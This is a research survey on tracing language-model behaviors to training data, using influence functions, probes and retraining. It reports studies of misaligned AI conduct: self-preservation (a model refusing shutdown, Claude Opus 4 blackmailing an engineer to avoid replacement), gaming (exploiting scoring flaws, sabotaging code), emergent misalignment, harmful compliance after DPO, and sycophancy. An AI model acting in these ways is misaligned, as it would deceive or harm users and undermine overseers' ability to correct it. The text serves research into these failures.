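BM25 was about twice as good at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction two and a half times as much. The classifier's mistakes can't explain the contrast. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues used existing annotations of which sentences state each fact. An extra training step on one of those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar ranked highest. When only the top sentence for each fact was used, the average increases were 0.89 and 1.90 points.

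Many influential passages make an answer more likely without stating it. For the claim that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have guessed the city from the name. Across all the facts, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer. Some top passages were noise, such as a podcast announcement for the claim that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

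However, this test, like the one Li, Le and colleagues used, measures the effect of one training step rather than the effect of removing an example. A sentence that taught the model a fact early in training may have no effect when the model trains on it again at the end. The test also suits TrackStar, because gradient methods estimate the effect of such a step.

In Chang and colleagues' results, sentences that explicitly state a fact may look weak largely because they were tested after the model had learned what they say. TrackStar's sentences moved the answer 2.2 times as much as the sentences known to state the fact when the model got the fact right (0.69 points against 0.32), but only 1.3 times as much when it got the fact wrong (1.42 against 1.10). Retraining without the sentences that state the fact could show a larger effect, but Chang and colleagues considered that infeasible at this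 scale.

### Themes, procedures and facts

How closely the notions agree also depends on the behavior and on the model's size. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, examined a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down because it wants to go on existing and learning. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short strings of words with the reply but had little else in common, so a search for shared words might have produced a similar list. One of the texts was about Anglican churches in colonial America that "had grown accustomed to existing under their own authority".

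In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential text was a scene from a science fiction novel in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal behind. The next described a man close to death in a desert. Both had few words in common with the model's reply, but they shared its theme of wanting to survive. For this kind of behavior, influence matches word overlap less closely as models grow. For facts, Chang and colleagues found the opposite trend, with TrackStar's top passages stating the fact more often as models grew larger and trained longer.

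Grosse and colleagues also found that influence fell almost to zero when a training text mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the query. BM25, which ignores word order, would score both versions the same.

The shutdown result gives no reason to expect that deleting a few novels would have prevented the refusal. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the reply, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on the pretrained model and searched only part of its corpus. They checked their scores against Bae and colleagues' response function, not against retraining. The influence was also spread over many texts.

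*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million pretraining documents for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. It almost never appeared there for the mathematical questions, even when the 5 million documents contained it.

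In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to have a similar influence on answers to other questions of the same type. For questions about the slope of a line, the top documents often contained a formula or code for calculating it. Each document also had less influence on a mathematical answer than on a factual one, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents and were not retrieving stored answers.

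Part of the overlap between questions might come from their shared wording, since Kim and colleagues found that gradients often match by format. But a shared format would not by itself make formulas for the slope rank highest. If the conclusion is right, memorization and word overlap are poor guides to this behavior, and removing any single document would change little.

Later work supports the idea that procedures matter, though it tests somewhat different claims. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short warm-up on abstract, algorithm-like data made later pretraining on ordinary text, code or mathematics more effective. This evidence comes from changing the training data, so an influence ranking alone could not provide it. But the warm-up data is quite unlike the web documents that Ruis and colleagues ranked. Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which leaving out worked examples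 stopped a small model from learning arithmetic, comes closer to testing the same claim.

### How much of the disagreement is error

Notions of responsibility can disagree greatly just because they measure different things. In the clothing experiment, Li and colleagues calculated the rankings by loss and by raw score exactly, and the two still differed widely.

Estimation error can be just as damaging. Chang and colleagues measured the effect of one more training step, and the gradient dot product is the textbook way to predict that effect. But the passages it ranked highest raised the answer's probability by only 0.04 points. Scaling the gradients to length one increased the gain to 1.95 points, although scaling discards information that the exact prediction needs. Chang and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced noise, since long, irrelevant passages with large gradients had often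 filled the top of the unscaled list. Such errors grow with the size of the search. The reciprocal rank of TRAK, a gradient method, fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact to 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences.

Often both causes are present. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly on language models in most of their tests. They attributed this partly to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, which more accurate computation would fix. It would not fix the other two problems they identified: fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the definition itself, because a change in the parameters need not produce a matching change in behavior.

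Deleting the documents with the highest influence scores can have little effect even when the scores contain useful information. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Zachary Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to trace toxicity in a small language model. Dropping the top-ranked tenth of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The researchers then scored individual tokens, subtracted the influence that those tokens also had on harmless text, and discouraged the model from learning the worst 2%. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Ranking and deleting whole documents was a poor way to use the information in the scores. Because the second attempt changed both the scoring and the treatment of the data, it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

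Different families of methods probably disagree mostly because they measure different things. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on the label, however precisely one computes it, and self-influence doesn't depend on the query. Among gradient methods, how much of the disagreement comes from calculation error depends on the model. In the networks that Bae and colleagues studied, calculation error accounted for only a small part of the gap between influence scores and retraining. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that it accounts for a much larger part at the scale of a pretraining corpus, where methods with the same aim differed by a factor of nearly 50 on the same test.

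Nobody has measured the exact effects of removing examples from a large model's pretraining data, so a disagreement between two scores could have either cause. Matlin and colleagues propose checking estimates against retraining in small models before rejecting an explanation that fails. That check can expose a bad estimator, but the result has to carry over to larger models, and for the shutdown query the most influential texts changed completely with scale.

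## Tracing deceptive and other misaligned behavior

Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand examples takes so little computation that researchers can repeat it dozens of times. If a model picks up a bad behavior in fine-tuning, they can therefore check an attribution method by retraining, which is impractical for the pretraining of a large model. Many of these checks use emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain.

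Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) summarizes their findings. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on 8 selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad misbehavior largely disappeared.

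This makes a good test for attribution because researchers know which examples are bad. They can check whether a method ranks those examples first, then delete the top-ranked examples, fine-tune again and measure the group removal effect. The misbehavior also looks nothing like the data that caused it, so a method can't succeed just by matching words.

The weak point is the behavior measure, which is usually the share of a model's answers to a few dozen fixed questions that a judge model labels misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that this measure can mislead. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but when given a system prompt about coding, it still gave many to two of them. A model that passes the standard test after filtering may also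 still behave this way in other contexts.

### Mixtures of good and bad data

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, wrong medical advice, insecure code or mistaken solutions to school mathematics problems. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and had a judge model score the replies from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy. They then ranked the training examples with Concept Influence, its two projection shortcuts and ordinary influence functions, and fine-tuned again on different parts of each ranking.

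Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait scores, and training on only those examples raised them. Training on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the selected examples gave a score roughly ten times higher. In some cases, training on the top 10% to 20% of the data produced a more evil model than training on all of it.

Part of that increase may come from leaving out the harmless half. A random sample of the insecure code might also have scored well above 1, so the comparison doesn't show that a few insecure examples are much worse than the rest.

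Concept Influence performed best across the datasets. The projection shortcuts, which use only similarity to a probe, beat ordinary influence functions when the bad data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. On the mathematics data, the plain projection sometimes failed to find the bad examples at all. A wrong step in a calculation doesn't look evil, even if training on it makes a model behave that way, so similarity is least reliable in the cases where emergent misalignment is most surprising.

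Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter base model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the plain projection ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The differences in evil score are small on a 100-point scale, and since the score rose with the amount of data, some of the reduction may come from training on less.

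### When every example is bad

Testing whether some bad examples do more harm than others requires a dataset in which every example is bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter SFT version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 pieces of wrong or unsafe career advice. They then asked the fine-tuned model 44 questions, ten times each, and had a judge model score the answers.

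To get a smooth measure of the behavior, they took the misaligned model's answers and weighted each answer's gradient by its judged score relative to the average for that question. This weighting picks out what separates bad answers from good ones, rather than what all the answers share. They then removed 20% of the training examples in various ways and fine-tuned the model 12 times for each way, with different seeds and data orders.

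| Examples removed (20% of the data) | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to a safety classifier | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to the classifier | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information, since removing one selection of examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers and removing another of the same size raised it. Repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of training steps constant made almost no difference. But the rate fell only from 45% to 40%, which is not enough to make the model safe.

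Another experiment explains why deletion had so little effect. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. If a random 5% is enough to produce the behavior, any 20% is dispensable. The cause is therefore spread across many examples, though some contribute more than others. With only 5% of the data, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to about 60%, depending on which examples were selected.

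Deleting bad advice made the model worse, even though Paulo and colleagues found that the least influential examples could still misalign a model when they were the only training data. The four-example model shows how both can be true. A fifth example with input (1, 0) and label 0.3 raises f(q) from 0 to 0.15 when it is the only example, but lowers f(q) from 0.50 to 0.46 when added to the other four. Mildly bad advice might similarly limit how much a model learns from worse advice, although Paulo and colleagues did not establish that this is the reason.

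Some of an example's influence also comes from how well it teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential 20% of examples gave bad advice in the trained domain just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on all the examples.

The most influential examples differed between models. Influence scores from different seeds of the same model had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Across models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for a similar dataset of automotive advice, and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Filtering Olmo's data with another model's scores generally worked less well than filtering it with Olmo's own. A developer therefore can't assume that a list of dangerous examples from one model will work for another.

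Paulo and colleagues looked for a readable property that would explain the rankings. They had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate. Selecting data by these ratings also changed the misalignment rate less than selecting it by influence.

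Recognizing bad examples is also different from predicting their effect. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for an influence function. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by the classifier.

### An accidental fault in real preference data

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault in the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The fault arose by accident, unlike the bad advice above, which researchers used language models to produce on purpose. After SFT, the model refused requests such as writing a message to spread false information about a competitor. After DPO, it often complied if the request also included an instruction about form, such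 as a 50-word limit. Without that instruction, the model refused both before and after DPO.

Xiao and Aranguri ranked the 378,000 preference pairs used for DPO in four steps:

1. They collected 150 harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered.
2. They ran both replies to each request through the SFT model and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the harmful reply. The mean of these differences was their probe.
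3. For each preference pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen answer.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine between this difference and the probe.

Unlike plain similarity, this similarity score depends on the direction in which an example trains the model, so swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of the score. The top-ranked pairs had a chosen answer that complied with an offensive request and a rejected answer that declined it, while the lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern.

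They then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint. They measured harmfulness in 100 replies to each of 120 prompts from real user conversations.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Drop the data from the four worst of the 20 models that generated it | 84% |

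Only the first row estimates a group removal effect for the pairs that the probe found. They made up 8% of the data, and without them the model would have shown less than half as much of the behavior. Swapping the answers reduced the behavior by 78%, but the original pairs weren't necessarily responsible for that much of it, because swapping also teaches the opposite lesson. Swapping also slightly reduced mathematical performance. The last row suggests that the problem was spread across the output of a few source models, including pairs that the probe ranked lower, though dropping whole sources may also have removed a different amount of data.

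The probe did better than a judge model and a gradient method when each removed 30,000 pairs, but worse when each removed the smallest number tested. Once built, the probe ranked the dataset for about $30 of computation, compared with about $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge. Goodfire had the advantage of a public checkpoint from just before the behavior appeared, which isn't always available.

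*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applies a similar method to dishonesty. After fine-tuning on wrong answers in four domains, models shifted most along the persona vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism, and the shift was larger when the answers were more wrong. The same traits showed up when the researchers ran the datasets through the base model before fine-tuning. Developers could use this as an early warning, but it is based on similarity, so they would still have to retrain the model to find out which examples mattered.

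### The source of a disposition and the data that brings it out

If fine-tuning on 300 pieces of bad career advice can make a model broadly harmful, the model probably already had much of what it needed for that behavior. Fine-tuning data can bring out a disposition that came from somewhere else.

Nadaf looked for the disposition in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. He ran the same answers through the model once after a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the activations gave him a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. When he removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data, misaligned answers dropped from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the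 original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

So the fine-tuning data can't have been the original source of these directions. Their source is unclear because Nadaf extracted them from a model that had already been through post-training. Removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, which may explain part of the result, since the model then had no such behavior to generalize from.

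Nadaf also measured how the first gradient step would change the model. A step on insecure code favored misaligned answers slightly more than a step on the same code presented as educational, as one would expect. But a step on harmless conversation favored misaligned answers more than either, when measured by the cosine between gradients. Someone who relied on the gradient notion alone would have concluded that the harmless conversation was most responsible for the misalignment.

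*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) directly tests the role of earlier training, using small models that learn artificial tasks. The researchers varied how much of a "misaligned" version of the tasks the models saw in pretraining, trained them on the aligned version, and then gave them eight steps of narrow misaligned training. On tasks that were harder to learn, broad misalignment depended on the earlier exposure. In those cases, removing either the pretraining exposure or the fine-tuning could prevent the behavior, just as removing either the lightning or the dropped match could prevent the fire in Halpern's wet forest.

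Later data can also override earlier data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 110 billion parameters to choose ships for trade routes. In one experiment, they trained a model first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

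Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit lowered this to 13%. Under the removal notion, those 164 examples are a concentrated cause of the profit-seeking, because replacing them with ambiguous ones would restore the charter-following. Yet both models knew the charter and endorsed it about equally in conversation, so someone who measured behavior by what the models said about their motives would have concluded that the 164 examples had no effect.

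### Web documents that activate misalignment features

Emergent misalignment might draw on pretraining texts about villains and manipulators. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for such texts. These networks break a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once.

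Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and attempts to bypass safety rules were more active in these models than in models fine-tuned on good advice. They then strengthened selected features in the models trained on good advice. About a fifth of those features produced misaligned answers, and strengthening one of them made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned. Random features from the same candidate pool almost never produced misaligned answers.

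Of one million web documents, those that most strongly activated 23 of the features that had produced misalignment often described villains, domination or coercive control. Some features had no clear subject and responded to a mocking or cynical tone instead.

Strengthening a feature is a causal test of how the model works, but the documents are linked to the feature only by similarity. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this. They also don't know whether the documents were in the models' training data, which is not public, so they used an open corpus as a stand-in. The ranking therefore identifies a kind of text that might have shaped the features. Showing that it did would require pretraining with and without such text.

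They did test a weaker claim, that fine-tuning on the documents would bring out misalignment. They turned top-ranked documents for three features into question-and-answer pairs, keeping the original wording as far as possible. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 27B reached 10.4%, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. With pairs inspired by random documents, the rate was only 4.0% under the same settings.

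The subject of the documents therefore mattered, but so did the form of the new pairs. Either the question-and-answer style or something about model-written text could explain the difference. The failure of the original documents shows that a document can strongly activate a harmful feature without being enough to produce the harmful behavior. Those documents could still play a role in pretraining, where a model sees far more text and has no assistant character yet.

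### Retraining with different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to a removal test for pretraining data. They compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first had ordinary data. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other intelligent machines negatively, 9.3% of the pretraining data, and repeated other text to fill the gap. The last two had the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

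They then asked the models 4,174 questions that required choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in some of the questions but not the others.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
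| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is a group removal effect, so it supports a causal claim that no ranking of documents could support alone: text about AI raised the rate of misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. This doesn't show that stories about evil AI were responsible, because the filter also removed neutral and favorable text about AI. Adding more stories of misaligned AI also had a small effect, which didn't extend to situations that the stories left out. Each version was pretrained only once because a run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, so the variation between seeds is unknown.

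The result also depends on whether one measures it before or after post-training. Added stories of misaligned AI can make the base model worse, yet after SFT and DPO the model trained on them made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. When they added such stories only late in pretraining, some of the harm persisted after post-training. The benefit of the favorable stories also persisted. When both models were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on favorable stories made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

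However, the favorable stories did not protect models from emergent misalignment, so a disposition to make bad choices in stories about AI may have different sources from the one that bad advice brings out.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier found that training documents can change a model's behavior without demonstrating that behavior. In preliminary experiments, they trained models on texts that discussed whether Claude exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The models then exploited such flaws more or less often, depending on the texts' content. A search limited to examples of the behavior would miss these documents.

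### Anthropic's explanation of blackmail

Anthropic has publicly blamed blackmail by one of its models on a kind of training data. In a 2025 test by the company, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic later wrote that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

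The research behind this statement, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), gives a more complicated explanation. It considers whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, either in the safety data or elsewhere, and concludes that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, with no examples of an AI using tools to act on its own. The paper argues that in this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.

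They offer several pieces of evidence:

- Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.
- Training on documents about Claude's intended character, together with stories of admirable AIs, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.
- Reinforcement learning afterward lowered misalignment further, which suggests that it wasn't the cause.

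This evidence comes from adding good text rather than removing the suspected text. In the four-example model, adding enough examples labeled 0 lowers the output regardless of what made it high. Kutasov and colleagues found another remedy that contained no stories about AI. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Its average rate of misaligned actions across three tests, including blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. If a remedy's success identified the source of a behavior, this result would point to a lack of ethical advice at least as strongly as the other result points to science fiction.

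A gap in the data also fits none of the four notions of responsibility well, because there is no example to remove, no gradient to measure and no text to compare with the output. Researchers can only add the missing examples and see what changes, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

The similar blackmail rates across companies are consistent with a shared source such as web text. But the models also faced the same scenario, and the companies may have had similar gaps in their safety training. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) warns that even good evidence for a mechanism of deception may not show where the underlying objective came from. If a prompt supplies a goal that deception would serve, the model's deception is weak evidence that training gave it such a goal. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that studies of deception and emergent misalignment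 often overinterpret what models do, partly because the studies lack sufficient causal interventions.

The blackmail rate also doesn't fully measure the disposition. Kutasov and colleagues report that after training on similar scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed, but it still misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes further failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

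A direct test of Anthropic's explanation would pretrain one model with the suspect stories and another without them, give both the same post-training, and compare them in a range of scenarios. Tice and colleagues' filtering experiment comes closest. Their base model trained without text about AI still made more than two-thirds as many misaligned choices in the covered situations as the ordinary one. The model was much smaller and answered multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's explanation, but it gives reason to doubt that stories about evil AI are the only source.

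## Sycophancy and other behaviors spread across the data

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gives way to users in 12% of cases before DPO and 32% afterward. Blank and colleagues looked for the preference pairs responsible by inspecting the DPO data, ranking the pairs and retraining on subsets of them. They concluded that the cause is spread across the data.

The data consists of 260,000 preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, called delta pairs here, Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. A student model is meant to learn from the difference, or delta, in quality. For another 125,000, the judged pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those written by a pool of 23 open models. The remaining 10,000 pairs are longer conversations.

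### Pairs that contain no sycophancy

A direct example of giving way to the user needs at least two turns, and only 4% of the pairs have more than one. Blank and colleagues searched these and found 11 in which the user corrected the model on a fact. In all 11, both answers did what the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better.

A language model labeled each answer in the dataset by whether it endorsed the user's view. About 5.9% of the chosen answers did, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Someone who read the data would expect training on it to make a model slightly less sycophantic.

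They then trained the SFT model on different versions of the data.

| Further training | Rate of giving way |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the delta pairs | 35% |
| DPO on the delta pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The paper's appendix gives 38.1% instead of 35% for the delta pairs, which doesn't affect the comparison. Swapping the labels lowered the rate from 35% to 0.6% without changing any of the text, so no score computed only from the texts could have predicted the drop. The chosen answers alone can't explain the effect of DPO either, since training the model to imitate them produced less than half of the increase. The contrast between the two models that wrote the answers is responsible for the increase. Six other training methods that use such contrasts raised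 the rate at least as much as DPO.

The DPO formula suggests why. It in effect gives an answer y the reward β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)]. If model C wrote every chosen answer and model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is log[p_C(y)/p_R(y)], where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models give the answer. A student that learns this reward becomes more like C wherever C and R differ, even on subjects absent from the data. Sycophancy can be one of those differences, since Qwen3-32B gives way to users 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B.

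Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 students on answers from other pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates, but it predicted some results poorly. Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3-4B (5.3% against 6.7%), so preferring its answers should have made a student a little less sycophantic. Instead, the student's rate rose to 24.5%, and with the labels reversed it fell to 6.6%. In the Qwen3 family, preferring the larger model's answers always raised the rate, so the cause may be something else that varies with size. In the OLMo 2 family, however, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and preferring its answers raised the student's rate to 17.9%. The contrast between the two models' answers clearly matters, but the effect may not come from the difference in their sycophancy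 rates.

The two halves of the data also show that responsibility depends on what else is in the training set. The judged pairs raise the rate from 12.5% to 21.1% when they are the only preference data, but removing them from the full dataset also raises it, from 31.6% to 35%. They can teach the model to give way, but they seem to weaken the stronger effect of the delta pairs.

### Why deleting the top-ranked pairs had no effect

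Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs with the probe method that Xiao and Aranguri had used on OLMo 2. Deleting as many as 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, whereas Xiao and Aranguri had reduced a different fault by 63% by deleting 30,000 pairs.

A separate experiment shows that the filter had little chance of working. The rate was 14.3% after training on 10,000 random delta pairs, 17.9% on 20,000, 27.3% on 50,000 and 31.1% on 75,000, which is about the same as on the full dataset. Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had been delta pairs, 65,000 others would have remained. Up to 75,000, each thousand pairs adds about a quarter of a percentage point, so removing one pair has far too small an effect to measure. The behavior is overdetermined, although the pairs are not copies of each other.

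Blank and colleagues infer that one could remove over 70% of the dataset without affecting sycophancy. That is true if the remaining 75,000 examples are all delta pairs, as they were in this experiment. A random 75,000 examples from the full dataset would include only about 36,000 delta pairs and might well produce less sycophancy.

The filter failed either because the pairs have similar effects or because the probe can't tell which ones matter. If some pairs had much larger effects than others, an accurate ranking could identify the 60,000 with the largest effects, and deleting them should have helped. Blank and colleagues also tried a second ranking method, described below. It failed on this data too, which makes similar effects more likely. They didn't try influence functions.

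### How two studies of the same model disagree

Yang and colleagues examined the same checkpoints of Olmo 3, along with those of two other open models, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used three benchmarks:

- SycEval challenges the model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions.
- A set of opinion questions by Ethan Perez and colleagues measures how often the model sides with a view that the user has stated.
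- ELEPHANT measures whether the model flatters people who ask for personal advice, for example by validating their feelings or accepting their assumptions.

In each of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the SFT model scored at least 92% as high as it did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average.

The wording of the user's challenge explains most of the conflict. In the 11 challenges behind the 12% and 32% figures, the user tells the model that it is wrong but doesn't offer another answer, as in "Are you sure?" In SycEval's challenges, the user always names a wrong answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six challenges of that kind and reported the results in an appendix. The table compares the measures for Olmo 3 7B.

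| Behavior measure | After SFT | After DPO | SFT as a share of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way, no other answer named (Blank and colleagues) | 12.5% | 31.6% | 40% |
| Gives way, wrong answer named (Blank and colleagues) | 97.5% | 96.7% | 101% |
| SycEval, wrong answer named (Yang and colleagues) | 60.5% | 63.8% | 95% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion (Yang and colleagues) | 79.6% | 81.8% | 97% |
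| Flatters in personal advice (Yang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 87.9% | 95% |

Both studies find that DPO changes little when the user names a wrong answer. In the test that requires a single-letter answer, the rate of giving way starts at 97.5%, so it has almost no room to rise. The rate starts lower in SycEval, perhaps because the model can write a full reply. The swapped labels had a limited effect for a similar reason. The student trained on them almost never gave way to a bare challenge, but it gave way in 81.7% of cases when the user named a wrong answer.

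The studies also agree that Tülu 3 gave way to challenges less often after DPO, although Yang and colleagues found that its agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. Tülu 3's preference pairs all came from a pool of judged answers. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate of giving way rose from 11.4% after SFT to 27.0% after DPO. Whether preference training makes a model give way more or less often therefore depends on which answers the dataset contrasts.

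Averages can also hide large changes in opposite directions. On posts in which other readers had judged the writer to be at fault, DPO made Olmo 3 validate the writer more often (from 74% to 88%) but accept the writer's account of events less often (from 88% to 71%). Whether the model became more sycophantic depends on how much weight each measure is given.

Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints gives the group removal effect of all the preference data, because skipping DPO leaves the SFT model. Measuring the effect of removing the SFT data would require running DPO on a model without SFT, which neither team did. The base model already scored 78.4% on SycEval, and SFT lowered that score, so a high score after SFT doesn't necessarily mean that the SFT data taught the behavior.

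To find out which data might have taught sycophancy, Yang and colleagues built a probe from the opinion questions and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For Olmo 3, preference data scored slightly higher on average than SFT data. But the model saw about 17 times as many SFT examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets all came from SFT. They conclude that exposure to sycophancy may be greatest during SFT, but acknowledge that the scores don't prove causation.

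The scores are especially weak evidence in the case of Olmo 3. Adding the probe's direction to the model's activations raised its sycophancy by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, well within the margin of error. A dataset's average score also does not reflect which answer in each pair was chosen, and the swapped labels show that this choice can determine the result. The highest-scoring texts tended to contain words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the probe may partly measure a cheerful tone.

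### Human preferences and reward signals

A common explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn this preference from people's ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured this preference in three collections of human judgments. They used a language model to rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

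| Dataset | Who judged | More agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
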